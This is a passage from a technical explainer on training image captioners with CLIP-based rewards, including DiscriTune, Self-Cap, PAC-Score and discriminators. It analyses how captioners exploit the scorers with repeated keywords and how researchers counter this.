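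The search also over-optimised. Longer prompts always reached a higher similarity with the image under the CLIP model that guided the search. But Wen and colleagues also generated images from the prompts and compared them with the originals, using a larger CLIP model not used in the search. In this comparison, prompts of 16 tokens did best and longer ones did worse.

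## Does comparing an image with similar ones make captions more distinctive?

CLIPScore compares a caption only with its own image, so a generic caption can score as high as a specific one. Suppose a captioner describes a photograph of boats, and the dataset contains two similar photographs. The table gives the cosine similarity between each caption, one generic and one specific, and each of the three images.

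| Caption | Target | Lookalike A | Lookalike B | CLIPScore | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Specific | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.997 |

The two captions tie on CLIPScore, so training on it has no reason to prefer the specific one. The last column comes from a softmax over the three images at a temperature of 0.01, which corresponds to the cap on CLIP's scaling factor. There the captions are far apart. A contrastive reward uses this comparison, most simply as a log-probability:

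$$R(c, I, D) = \log\frac{\exp(s(c,I)/\tau)}{\sum_{I'\in D\cup\{I\}}\exp(s(c,I')/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is CLIP's cosine similarity and $D$ is a set of other images, called distractors. The generic caption scores −0.86 and the specific one −0.003. This reward is the negative of the text half of CLIP's training loss, but it is used to train the captioner while CLIP stays fixed. Luo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues built similar comparisons into their rewards before CLIP existed, and Chaffin and colleagues later compared each caption with other captions as well.

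The comparison also changes which tricks raise the reward. Suppose that adding "in background" to a caption raises its cosine similarity with all three images by 0.02. CLIPScore rises by 0.05, but the contrastive reward stays the same because the common factor cancels. Stock phrases like this should therefore stop spreading across captions.

Repeating a word that fits only the target still increases the reward, by an amount that depends on the rest of the caption. If the repetition raises the target's cosine by 0.02 and leaves the others unchanged, the generic caption gains 0.69 and the specific one gains 0.003. A caption that already singles out its image therefore gains almost nothing from more keywords. But the formula doesn't measure grammar, so an ungrammatical caption that singles out its image scores as well as a grammatical one.

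### DiscriTune

In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained captioners on this reward alone, with no CIDEr term or grammar score, and called the method DiscriTune. Their main captioner was ClipCap, which connects a frozen CLIP image encoder to GPT-2 through a small network, much as ESPER does. One version had already been trained on COCO by teacher forcing, and another on Conceptual Captions, whose captions are alt-texts from the web.

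At each training step, the captioner generated one caption for each of 100 images by greedy decoding. A frozen CLIP compared each caption with all 100 images, so the other 99 served as random distractors. Dessì and colleagues subtracted a running mean of past rewards as the baseline, then updated GPT-2 and the small network with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. They made 20 passes through COCO (about 24,000 updates) and two through the much larger Conceptual Captions (about 56,000).

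The baseline matters more than usual because the reward is a log-probability, which is never positive. Without a baseline, training makes every sampled caption less likely, however good it is. In a trial on Flickr photographs, the captioner trained without one found the right image among 100 only 34.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% with the running mean and 97.4% with self-critical training's greedy baseline. This fits Chaffin and colleagues' explanation of how negative rewards can ruin a captioner.

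The published formula for the reward has no temperature, and it is unclear whether the program used one. If the program used plain cosines, the probabilities in the boat example would be 0.33 and 0.35, and the reward would be little more than the caption's cosine with the target image minus its average cosine with all the images. It would still cancel out any gain from stock phrases, but it would no longer level off once a caption had singled out its image.

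The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. R@1 is measured on a pool of 100 images, so it is much higher than the values for 5,000 images in earlier experiments.

| Captioner's dataset | R@1 | R@1 of human captions | CIDEr | CIDEr on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 74.2 → 84.8 | 76.3 | 108.6 → 105.4 | 23.7 → 28.0 |
| Conceptual Captions | 82.5 → 94.4 | 81.6 | 87.2 → 55.3 | 37.0 → 53.2 |

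On COCO, retrieval improved by more than 10 points and CIDEr barely fell. On Conceptual Captions, CIDEr fell by more than a third, but the same fine-tuned captioner became much better at matching COCO's human captions (last column), without training on them. Strings of keywords would have scored worse on both datasets, so the captioner had probably moved away from the style of alt-texts rather than from English. For one picture, the alt-text and the original captioner both gave "digital art selected for the #", and DiscriTune gave "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

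The retrieval gains are weaker evidence, because the same version of CLIP supplied the captioner's image vectors, the reward and the test. Dessì and colleagues repeated the experiment with BLIP, a captioner with its own image encoder. After a single pass through COCO, its R@1 on Flickr rose from 75.1 to 80.8 and its CIDEr from 70.6 to 74.8. The captioner therefore doesn't need to share CLIP's image encoder to benefit, although CLIP still supplied both the reward and the retrieval test.

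### Could people find the right image?

The human test avoids this problem. Dessì and colleagues took 500 images from Conceptual Captions and grouped each with its nine nearest neighbours according to CLIP, leaving out near-duplicates. Mechanical Turk workers read a caption and picked the image they thought it described, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They were right 47.6% of the time with DiscriTune's captions, 42.8% with human captions and 36.2% with the original captioner's.

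The 11-point gain over the original captioner is solid, and is the best evidence that the captioner learns something people can use from the contrastive reward. Its lead over human captions is less certain. If each caption had one reader, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in eight. The human captions were also easy to beat, because they were alt-texts, which often rely on the page around them. In Luo and colleagues' test on COCO, where annotators were asked to describe the picture itself, human captions easily beat the machine's.

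The vocabulary shifted towards visible details, as one would hope. Dessì and colleagues listed the ten adjectives most strongly associated with DiscriTune's captions and with human ones. DiscriTune's list includes "red", "green", "blue", "black", "pink", "yellow" and "purple", while the human list includes words like "new", "other" and "musical", which describe little of what is in the picture.

A helpful caption could still be wrong. In one case, DiscriTune wrongly described an avatar as a bird but also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for the worker to find the image. Both this kind of test and the reward count such a caption as a success.

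### Comparing with a group of similar images

Most random distractors are easy to rule out. If a batch contains one picture of boats, "a group of boats" may already identify it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Distinctive Image Captioning via CLIP Guided Group Optimization*, compared each COCO image with its five most similar ones instead. CLIP's training never compared images with images, so they went through the text and counted an image as similar if one of its reference captions had a high cosine with the target image. With $S$ for this group, their "group embedding gap" is

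$$G(I,c) = s(I,c) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{I'\in S} s(I',c)$$

and the full reward is

$$r(c) = 0.1\cdot\text{CIDEr}(c) + 10\cdot G(I,c)$$

In the boat example, the gap is 0.005 for the generic caption and 0.065 for the specific one, so the specific caption's reward is 0.6 higher. Each further 0.01 of gap adds another 0.1 to the reward, which doesn't level off as the softmax does at a low temperature.

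Zhang and colleagues applied this reward to seven captioners that had already gone through teacher forcing and self-critical training on CIDEr. R@1 in the pool of 5,000 rose by 2 to 7 points for all seven, and CIDEr fell by 3 to 15. They also tested the parts of the reward separately on their strongest captioner, X-LAN, a recurrent network with attention. All the runs in the table start from the captioner in the first row.

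| Further training of X-LAN | R@1 | R@10 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 57.7 | 130.0 |
| 10 more passes with CIDEr | 21.8 | 58.0 | 130.5 |
| CIDEr + similarity to the target | 25.9 | 64.9 | 120.7 |
| CIDEr + gap | 28.1 | 67.2 | 121.7 |
| Gap only | 32.8 | 72.8 | 17.4 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the reward subtracts the similarity to other images, so they are the most direct test of this section's question. Subtracting it raised R@1 by 2.3 points at about the same CIDEr. Rewarding plain similarity had already added 4.1 points over further CIDEr training, so the comparison with other images accounts for roughly a third of the total gain. However, R@5 fell from 52.4 to 50.3. This may be a misprint, because two weaker captioners trained on the full reward have a higher R@5 than X-LAN.

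The last row shows that comparing similar images does not keep captions fluent. Without CIDEr, the captions degraded almost as badly as Cho and colleagues' did with CLIPScore alone. Zhang and colleagues' example describes a woman eating cake and contains "with lit candles" three times. The repeated phrase is specific to the picture, unlike the "motion stance" endings in Cho and colleagues' captions. One example proves little, but this kind of failure is to be expected from a reward that removes the gain from stock phrases but still favours repeated keywords.

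Adding a CIDEr term with a very small weight prevented this. If the reward uses CIDEr without the usual multiplication by 100, a fall from 130.0 to 17.4 lowers the reward by 0.11, which a rise of 0.011 in the gap would offset. With the CIDEr term, the average gap rose by 0.010 and the captions stayed readable.

People confirmed the improvement in two studies by Zhang and colleagues, which collected 1,200 responses in total. In one, users saw a caption and 21 images, the target and 20 similar ones, and ranked the images that fitted best. They ranked the target first for 21.9% of the captions from the CIDEr-trained X-LAN and 31.7% of those from the model trained with the full reward. In the other study, users compared the two models' captions side by side. They found the new caption more distinctive in 44.5% of cases and less distinctive in 8.3%, and more accurate in 16.7% and less accurate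 in 3.0%. The rest were ties. Neither study included captions from the model trained with plain similarity, so the results measure the effect of the whole reward, not the comparison alone.

### Random or similar distractors?

When the distractors are similar to the target image, a caption needs finer details to distinguish it. But Liu and colleagues found that a correct caption often fits the closest distractors too. The captioner can then raise its reward only by finding words that CLIP happens to score differently for the target and the distractors.

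Dessì and colleagues replaced 10 of the 99 random distractors with the images most similar to the target. On COCO, R@1 rose from 84.8 to 85.2 and CIDEr fell from 105.4 to 98.7. On Conceptual Captions images, R@1 fell from 83.6 to 82.0. They suspect that the harder task led the captioner to overfit the quirks of the frozen retriever. However, they tested retrieval only against random images, a test in which finer details hardly matter.

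Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, built a better test of distinctiveness called TrueMatch. It uses groups of three, five or seven very similar COCO images and measures whether a caption can be matched to its own image within the group. They assembled the groups with CLIP, then removed unsuitable ones by hand, which left 254 groups of three and 93 of seven.

In their rerun of DiscriTune, training with random distractors did little to help captions capture fine differences. R@1 among 100 random images rose from 76.5 to 83.7, but in groups of three similar images it rose only from 50.8 to 53.3, where guessing would give 33.3. They then trained with groups of similar images, starting with small groups and enlarging them with each pass. They also tried training the captioner's image encoder, which DiscriTune freezes, along with GPT-2.

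| Captioner's first training | Parts trained on the reward | Distractors | R@1, 100 random | R@1, groups of 3 | R@1, groups of 7 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | GPT-2 | Random | 83.7 | 53.3 | 38.4 | 108.2 |
| COCO captions | GPT-2 | Similar | 84.5 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 103.4 |
| COCO captions | GPT-2 and encoder | Random | 87.4 | 59.6 | 47.2 | 96.6 |
| COCO captions | GPT-2 and encoder | Similar | 85.8 | 67.2 | 53.6 | 84.2 |
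| Detailed captions | GPT-2 and encoder | Random | 90.7 | 62.6 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| Detailed captions | GPT-2 and encoder | Similar | 91.3 | 65.2 | 57.1 | 29.7 |

Similar distractors made almost no difference in groups of three when the encoder was frozen. This is plausible because GPT-2 cannot describe a detail that the image vector doesn't contain. When the encoder was trainable, similar distractors added 7.6 points, but CIDEr fell by another 12.

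The last two rows start from a captioner trained on longer captions, which language models had written by merging the five human captions with a machine description. CIDEr is much lower for long captions, so these two rows can be compared only with each other. Here similar distractors improved retrieval without lowering CIDEr. The gradual increase in group size seems to have protected CIDEr. Training with groups of 20 from the beginning gave slightly better retrieval in groups of three, at 66.5, but a CIDEr of only 24.8.

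Similar distractors therefore make captions more distinctive if the captioner can see and describe the differences. However, the evidence comes from CLIP alone. Gaur and colleagues used CLIP to choose the similar images, compute the reward and do the retrieval, and they did not ask people to find images from these captions.

After training, the captioners in all these methods receive only the target image, without the distractors to compare it with. If the distractors are known when the caption is written, the comparison can be made then. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener* (2023) uses CLIP to do this during captioning, with a setting that trades fluency for informativeness. In human evaluations, its captions beat those of earlier methods of this kind by 11% to 15% in accuracy.

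Distractors can also come from the same photograph. *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026) trains a model that locates an object in an image and describes it. The reward compares how well CLIP matches the description to the object's region and to the whole image, which discourages descriptions of the general scene. One of the baselines in *Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a different reward, which measures how similar the images retrieved with a caption are to the original. A caption that retrieves close lookalikes scores well, so this reward presumably puts less pressure on the captioner to tell them apart.

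### Why did DiscriTune's captions stay readable?

DiscriTune had no more protection for its language than Cho and colleagues' CLIPScore run, yet its CIDEr score on COCO fell by 3 points, compared with 99 for theirs. Dessì and colleagues credit the smaller drop to starting with a captioner that already wrote fluently. But Cho and colleagues' captioner was also fluent before training with the CLIP reward, although DiscriTune's GPT-2 had learned from far more text. DiscriTune's contrastive reward, small learning rate and short training could also explain the difference.

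DiscriTune's 24,000 updates on COCO scored about 2.4 million captions, close to the 2.8 million in Cho and colleagues' run. Stopping early did help limit the fall in CIDEr, though. When Gaur and colleagues trained for 100 passes instead of 20, with a learning rate of $9\times10^{-8}$, retrieval kept improving and CIDEr fell from 108.2 to 92.4. They attribute the small drop in the original experiment to early stopping. Still, their long run scored about four times as many captions as Cho and colleagues' run and ended with a CIDEr far above 11.2, so the number of captions can't explain the difference between the two methods.

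Zhang and colleagues' last run is evidence against the reward being the main explanation. Like DiscriTune, it compared images and had no CIDEr term, but it collapsed within 10 passes. Its learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, 500 times DiscriTune's. This points to the learning rate, but Zhang and colleagues also used a different captioner, similar distractors and a reward that doesn't level off, and a given learning rate can be large for one model and small for another. Gaur and colleagues report that higher rates made their training unstable. In informal tests, Dessì and colleagues found that the rate mainly affected training speed, as long as it wasn't large.

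To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train with plain cosine and with the contrastive reward at the same learning rates, and measure fluency. Dessì and colleagues did part of this. They trained ClipCap on Flickr for 10 passes with each of three rewards and measured retrieval among 100 images. Training with plain cosine similarity, which is in effect CLIPScore, gave 85.2%. A reward of 1 for a correct retrieval and 0 otherwise gave 85.3%, and the log-probability of a correct retrieval gave 86.2%. The one-point lead is doubtful, because their comparison of baselines reports 97.8% for what appears to be the same setting as the log-probability run.

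At this learning rate, plain similarity made captions nearly as easy to retrieve as the contrastive reward did, at least among random images. Dessì and colleagues give no CIDEr or fluency scores for the three runs. They report seeing no repetition or ungrammatical text, but don't say whether this includes the cosine run. If it does, the captions probably stayed readable mainly because of the small training steps rather than the comparison with other images.

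## Can the reward be taught to reject gamed captions?

A contrastive reward still doesn't measure grammar, so several groups after Cho and colleagues have tried to fix the scorer. They trained CLIP further on clean captions, trained it with gamed captions as negative examples, added a classifier that keeps learning alongside the captioner, or mixed CIDEr back into the reward.

### Training CLIP on cleaner captions

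*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (2023) introduced PAC-Score. Because clean captions are scarce, the method generates extra data for CLIP's further training. A captioner called BLIP writes an extra caption $c'$ for each image $v$, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes an extra image $v'$ for each human caption $c$. CLIP's matching loss $L$ then applies to three kinds of pairs:

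$$L_{\text{total}} = L(v,c) + \lambda_v L(v',c) + \lambda_t L(v,c')$$

PAC-Score uses $\lambda_v = 0.05$ and $\lambda_t = 0.1$, and training changes only the final projection of each encoder.

All the added pairs are good matches. The wrong answers are still ordinary captions of other images, so training never compares a well-written caption with a badly written one for the same image. It should move the scorer towards the style of captions without teaching it to reject gamed ones. This fits Ahmadi and Agrawal's finding that PAC-Score was even less sensitive to shuffled words than CLIPScore.

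PAC-Score is nevertheless a much better reward than CLIPScore. Moratelli and colleagues applied self-critical training to the same captioner with each score as the reward. In the table, the arrows go from the results with CLIPScore to the results with PAC-Score.

| Image encoder | CIDEr | R@1 | Repeated words per caption | Classified as grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 3.1 → 32.2 | 36.9 → 44.3 | 11.8 → 5.5 | 24.7% → 71.6% |
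| ViT-B/32 | 1.1 → 40.7 | 43.4 → 50.0 | 11.2 → 5.1 | 3.9% → 73.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.1 → 51.1 | 43.3 → 46.7 | 8.8 → 4.6 | 2.6% → 72.6% |

The retriever here is the original CLIP, so CLIP could match captions to their images more easily when the captioner was trained on PAC-Score than when it was trained on CLIP's own score. But training on PAC-Score still damaged the captions. Their CIDEr fell sharply, and the number of repeated words more than tripled.

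People also found these captions much better than those from CLIPScore alone. In Moratelli and colleagues' comparison, people preferred the PAC-Score captions to DiCO's in 44.6% of judgements for helpfulness and 40.6% for correctness. They preferred Cho and colleagues' captions to DiCO's far less often when the reward was CLIPScore alone, and slightly less often when it included the grammar head. The PAC-Score captioner probably had a stronger image encoder, so its lead over the grammar head may not come from the reward.

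Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, developed a successor called PAC-S++. It uses the same loss but trains every layer by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has only a few columns, and $A$ has the same number of rows. PAC-S++ uses four, so its correction to a 768 by 768 matrix has 6,144 weights to learn instead of 589,824. This makes it harder for the model to overfit COCO and lose what it learned from 400 million pairs.

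On Flickr8K-Expert, PAC-S++ correlates better with human grades (54.5) than PAC-Score (53.9) or CLIPScore (51.2) does. A version trained on COCO without generated data reached 53.9, so most of the gain over CLIPScore comes from the human captions.

As a reward, however, PAC-S++ did about as well as PAC-Score. With ViT-B/32, CIDEr was 36.3 and captions repeated 5.1 words; with ViT-L/14, CIDEr was 51.8 and captions repeated 4.2 words. The training settings differed slightly, but there is no sign that PAC-S++'s better agreement with people made it harder to game.

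Sarto and colleagues also tried rewards that use the reference captions, calculated like RefCLIPScore. These are the results with ViT-B/32:

| Reward | CIDEr | PAC-S++ score | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (teacher forcing only) | 112.4 | 0.712 | 1.5 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 0.744 | 12.2 |
| PAC-S++ | 36.3 | 0.755 | 5.1 |
| RefCLIPScore | 92.5 | 0.735 | 2.6 |
| PAC-S++ with references | 109.1 | 0.740 | 1.8 |

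Adding references improved the language far more than cleaner training data did. Even with the original CLIP, CIDEr rose from 1.1 to 92.5. PAC-S++ with references kept about two thirds of the gain in the PAC-S++ score and almost all of the original CIDEr. However, every training image then needs human captions, and the reward again favours what annotators happened to write. Sarto and colleagues report no R@1 for these runs, so it is unclear how much distinctiveness is lost.

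### Gamed captions as wrong answers

PAC-Score's training data contains no bad captions. To supply some, Moratelli and colleagues added captions from captioners that had already been trained on CLIP-based rewards. They call the method Self-Cap.

They first trained one captioner on CLIPScore and another on PAC-Score, using the versions with references, and had each describe the training images. Every image $v_i$ then has a human caption $c_i$ and two machine captions, $z_i^1$ and $z_i^2$, which serve as wrong answers. For a batch of $N$ images, CLIP's table of similarities now has $3N$ columns for the texts instead of $N$, and each image has to pick out its human caption from all of them:

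$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot c_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\exp(v_i\cdot c_j/\tau)+\exp(v_i\cdot z_j^1/\tau)+\exp(v_i\cdot z_j^2/\tau)\Big)}$$

The loss in the other direction, which matches each text to its image, covers only the human captions. A machine caption has no correct match in this direction, since treating its own image as the match would teach CLIP to score the caption highly.

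With batches of 256, each image has 767 wrong answers, of which 512 are machine captions. The two machine captions written for that image matter most. Suppose the human caption has a cosine of 0.30 and one of these two has 0.33. At a temperature of 0.01, and ignoring all other texts, the human caption gets a probability of about 0.05 and adds about 3 to the loss. If training moves the cosines to 0.32 and 0.28, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls almost to zero. The human and machine captions usually both name the right objects, so CLIP has to use other differences, such as repetition and word order.

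Moratelli and colleagues trained both encoders with rank-8 LoRA, then froze them and used the result as the reward in self-critical training. With RN50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 as the captioner's image encoder, CIDEr was 72.0, 81.4 and 82.7, well above the PAC-Score runs. The number of repeated words roughly halved, to between 2.2 and 2.7. R@1 was 37.7, 47.1 and 44.7, lower than with PAC-Score but at least 16 points higher than after teacher forcing. For a photograph of London, the PAC-Score captioner's output contained "at night" three times, while Self-Cap's was "The big ben clock tower towering over the city of London at night".

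The improvement also carried over to images unlike COCO's. On nocaps, a dataset with many objects that COCO's captions never mention, CIDEr was 46.3 for Self-Cap and 35.7 for PAC-Score with ViT-B/32.

Self-Cap improves only slightly on the grammar head. Cho and colleagues' captioner, which also used RN50, scored one point lower than Self-Cap on CIDEr and about two points lower on R@1, but its captions were slightly less repetitive. Self-Cap's main advantage here may be that it needs no separate grammar score.

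Moratelli and colleagues also tested which kinds of wrong captions helped. For comparison with the machine captions, they used hand-written rules to damage COCO captions in ways that imitate typical failures. The rules repeated or removed words, swapped two words, or replaced a word with a random one. All these runs used ViT-B/32.

| Wrong answers added to CLIP's training | CIDEr | RefCLIPScore |
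|---|---|---|
| Rule-damaged captions | 41.2 | 0.799 |
| Captions from the CLIPScore captioner | 57.3 | 0.801 |
| Captions from the PAC-Score captioner | 78.9 | 0.805 |
| Captions from both captioners | 81.4 | 0.808 |
| PAC-Score captioner + rule-damaged | 70.0 | 0.807 |
| Both captioners + rule-damaged | 60.4 | 0.808 |

Using only rule-damaged captions as bad examples gave about the same CIDEr as PAC-Score (40.7), which was trained without bad captions. Adding rule-damaged captions to the captions from both captioners lowered CIDEr by 21 points. RefCLIPScore didn't change, so part of that fall may reflect wording or length rather than quality. Still, the machine-generated captions were clearly more useful as bad examples than the rule-damaged ones.

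This is hard to reconcile with Cho and colleagues' success, since their grammar head was trained on captions corrupted in very similar ways. One possible explanation is that their grammar score is a separately weighted term, so an error lowers the reward however well the caption fits the image. In Self-Cap, a single cosine similarity has to reflect both grammar and content.

### A discriminator that keeps learning

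Self-Cap's scorer learns from the failures of earlier captioners and then stays fixed, so a new captioner may find errors that the earlier ones did not. Chaffin and colleagues keep CLIP fixed but let another part of the scorer, a discriminator, keep learning. The discriminator is a three-layer perceptron that takes CLIP's vector for a caption and estimates the probability $p_D(c)$ that a person wrote it. It first learns to tell human captions from those of a captioner trained by teacher forcing. During reinforcement learning, it trains at every step on the human captions in the batch and the captioner's latest output.

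This is the design of a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce convincing examples and another learns to detect them. The reward is

$$r(c) = 0.94\, r_{\text{sim}}(c) + 0.06\, p_D(c)$$

where $r_{\text{sim}}$ is a contrastive reward that works in two directions. For a caption $c$ of image $I$, with $s$ for CLIP's cosine similarity, it is

$$r_{\text{sim}}(c) = \tau\left(\log\frac{e^{s(c,I)/\tau}}{\sum_{x\neq c}e^{s(x,I)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s(c,I)/\tau}}{\sum_{I'\neq I}e^{s(c,I')/\tau}}\right)$$

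The texts $x$ are the human, greedy and beam-search captions of all images in the batch. The images $I'$ are the other images in the batch and some similar ones from the dataset. At a low temperature, only the closest rival counts in each sum, so

$$r_{\text{sim}}(c) \approx \big[s(c,I)-\max_{x\neq c} s(x,I)\big] + \big[s(c,I)-\max_{I'\neq I} s(c,I')\big]$$

If a caption has a cosine of 0.30 with its image, the best rival caption has 0.31 with that image, and the closest other image has 0.27 with the caption, the reward is (0.30 − 0.31) + (0.30 − 0.27) = 0.02. When the best rival is the greedy caption, the first bracket equals the advantage in self-critical training. Because both sums leave out the pair itself, the reward can be positive, unlike DiscriTune's.

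Even with a weight of only 0.06, the discriminator can offset gains in similarity, because those gains are small too. Raising a caption's cosine similarity with its own image by 0.01 adds 0.02 to $r_{\text{sim}}$ and 0.019 to the total reward, which a fall of 0.31 in $p_D$ would cancel.

Chaffin and colleagues also treat each human caption $c^*$ as if the captioner had sampled it. The training step becomes

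$$r(c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c) + r(c^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c^*)$$

The second part is teacher forcing that gives more weight to human captions that single out their image. A good discriminator gives human captions a $p_D$ close to 1, which adds almost 0.06 to their reward, so their weight is negative only if $r_{\text{sim}}$ falls below about −0.06. This part also exposes the captioner to words it would never sample, which should counteract the shrinking vocabulary that Honda and colleagues described.

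The captioner was the smallest version of OFA, a transformer trained on several image and text tasks. It first had two passes through COCO with teacher forcing, and Chaffin and colleagues then trained it for five more passes with different parts of the method. R@1 is reported both for retrieving images from captions and for retrieving captions from images. Self-BLEU measures how much the captions of different images overlap, so lower is better.

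| Training | R@1, caption to image | R@1, image to caption | CIDEr | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing (starting point) | 17.1 | 24.0 | 109.0 | 70.5 |
| Weighted teacher forcing only | 20.5 | 29.3 | 110.2 | 61.5 |
| Full method | 33.8 | 44.3 | 86.2 | 57.6 |
| Without weighted teacher forcing | 35.2 | 46.7 | 76.1 | 58.0 |
| Also without comparing images | 31.5 | 45.9 | 78.5 | 62.3 |
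| Greedy baseline and discriminator | 34.7 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 68.9 |
| Greedy baseline and fixed grammar head | 31.8 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 80.7 |

The last row repeats Cho and colleagues' training with their grammar head. Replacing that head with the discriminator raised R@1 in both directions and CIDEr by 5 points, though three other reference-based scores fell slightly. The clearest effect was on Self-BLEU, which fell by 12 points. The grammar head does not penalise a phrase like "in the background", however often it appears, but the discriminator can learn that captioners use the phrase more often than people do, and using it then lowers the reward.

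The choice of baseline caption affected CIDEr more than the discriminator did. When the strongest caption in the batch replaced the greedy caption as the baseline, CIDEr rose from 46.2 to 78.5, while R@1 fell in both retrieval directions. Chaffin and colleagues explain that a stronger baseline lowers the similarity part of the reward, which gives the discriminator more relative weight. They don't conclude that the stronger baseline gives a better trade-off between retrieval and writing quality.

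Comparing images as well as captions raised R@1 from 31.5 to 35.2 when captions were the queries, but hardly changed it when images were the queries. Adding weighted teacher forcing then raised CIDEr by 10 points and lowered R@1 by 1.4 points. Weighted teacher forcing alone beat the starting point on every measure in the table, but the starting point had five fewer passes of training, so some of that gain may come from longer training.

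The full method's captions are about as easy to retrieve as those from the grammar head, overlap much less and score 45 points higher on CIDEr. That gap probably overstates the method's advantage, because the same grammar head scored much higher on CIDEr in Cho and colleagues' own experiment and may have been a poor fit for this captioner or its settings. Chaffin and colleagues also used CLIP for retrieval and asked no human raters, so the evidence that people would prefer these captions is indirect.

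### Mixing CIDEr back in

The simplest fix is to add a word-overlap score to the unchanged CLIP-based score. Cho and colleagues had already tried the sum of CIDEr and CLIPScore. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied the weights given to the two kinds of score in *L-CLIPScore*. Their scorer is a compressed CLIP that has 52 million parameters instead of 151 million and agrees with human grades about as well as the original. They used it in self-critical training for 25 passes through COCO, after 15 passes of teacher forcing.

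| Weight of L-CLIPScore | Weight of CIDEr | CIDEr | L-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 114.5 | 76.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 116.2 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 115.3 | 77.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 116.7 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 47.2 | 82.3 |

When trained with L-CLIPScore alone, the captioner produced strings of repeated words for visible things. Li and colleagues blame the reliance on vector similarity, which rewards this repetition and doesn't require articles, prepositions or sentence structure. CIDEr adds the missing check on language.

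The results barely change between L-CLIPScore weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but CIDEr collapses at a weight of 1. As in Cho and colleagues' mixture, the different scales of the two scores probably explain this. Suppose a caption repeats a keyword and so gains 0.05 in L-CLIPScore over the greedy caption but loses 0.3 in CIDEr, before the usual multiplication by 100. With weights of 0.7 on L-CLIPScore and 0.3 on CIDEr, its total reward still falls by 0.055. The repetition raises the total reward only if the L-CLIPScore weight is above 0.86, and Li and colleagues tested nothing between 0.7 and 1.

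CIDEr therefore dominated all the mixtures. The best mixture gained 1.7 points of L-CLIPScore over CIDEr alone, compared with 6 points for L-CLIPScore alone. Zhang and colleagues gave CIDEr a much smaller share of their reward and still got readable captions, so Li and colleagues could probably have given it less weight. They didn't measure retrieval for these captioners, so it is unclear how distinctive the captions became.

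Another option is to use L-CLIPScore with references, calculated like RefCLIPScore. This raised CIDEr from 47.2 to 79.1, still far below the mixtures. The compressed model's similarity score for two captions is evidently a weaker check on language than counting shared word sequences.

CIDEr also has weaknesses as a guard against gamed captions. In Sarto and colleagues' runs, 24.7% of the captions from captioners trained on CIDEr with ViT-B/32 ended in a preposition, conjunction or determiner, compared with 0.3% after teacher forcing. One example is "Three people sitting on a bench on a." This is probably because "on a" matches many references, while the noun that should follow is less likely to match.

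### Fixed and adapting scorers

PAC-Score, Self-Cap and the CIDEr mixture all give the captioner a fixed target. This makes training simpler, but the captioner can keep exploiting any error left in the scorer. Self-Cap's captions still repeat about one word more than captions from teacher forcing. A natural next step would be to collect the new captioner's failures and train the scorer again. In text-only language models, over-optimisation shrank over several such rounds, but Moratelli and colleagues ran only one.

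An adapting scorer can learn to reject new tricks as they appear, but it brings the usual difficulties of adversarial training. Chaffin and colleagues found that even a simple classifier easily tells machine captions from human ones. If the discriminator becomes too good, it gives every machine caption a probability near zero, and the captioner can no longer learn which of its captions are more natural. The captioner also has to optimise a reward that changes at every step. In early experiments, training still diverged when the baseline was the average similarity in the batch. Weighted teacher forcing was partly a safeguard, because it can bring the captioner back to human language if its own samples go wrong.

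The discriminator also learns the style of COCO's captions, which are usually one short sentence about the main objects. A longer, more detailed caption is easy to recognise as machine-made, so it can lose reward even if it is correct and well written. Self-Cap probably has some of this bias too, since its correct answers come from COCO. Both scorers push captions towards COCO's style less than CIDEr does, because neither compares a caption with the references for its particular image. The captioner can mention a sign that all five annotators ignored, as long as the sentence looks like one a person might write.

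It is still unclear how much continued learning contributes. Chaffin and colleagues' fixed grammar head and adapting discriminator also differ in their training data, since the head learned from randomly damaged captions and the discriminator from the captioner's own output. Self-Cap improved a great deal with captioners' output and a fixed scorer. Freezing the discriminator after its first round of training would separate the effect of continued learning from that of the training data, but Chaffin and colleagues report no such run.

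## Can the captioner be held close to ordinary language?

A scorer's errors do less harm if the captioner can't change enough to exploit them. After teacher forcing, a captioner already writes fluent sentences, so one remedy is to penalise it for moving away from that starting point during reward training. ESPER's KL penalty worked this way, with a text-only language model as the starting point. Moratelli and colleagues used the same idea in DiCO, a method for training ordinary captioners. Its captions stayed readable even with the original CLIPScore as the scorer.

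### What a KL penalty aims for

For a given image, let $p_0(c)$ be the probability that the starting captioner gives to caption $c$, $p(c)$ the probability after training, and $r(c)$ the reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

$$\sum_c p(c)\,r(c)-\beta\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)}$$

which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting captioner. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in Gao and colleagues' curves.) Programs usually charge the penalty token by token, as ESPER did, while the reward arrives only once, at the end of the text, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

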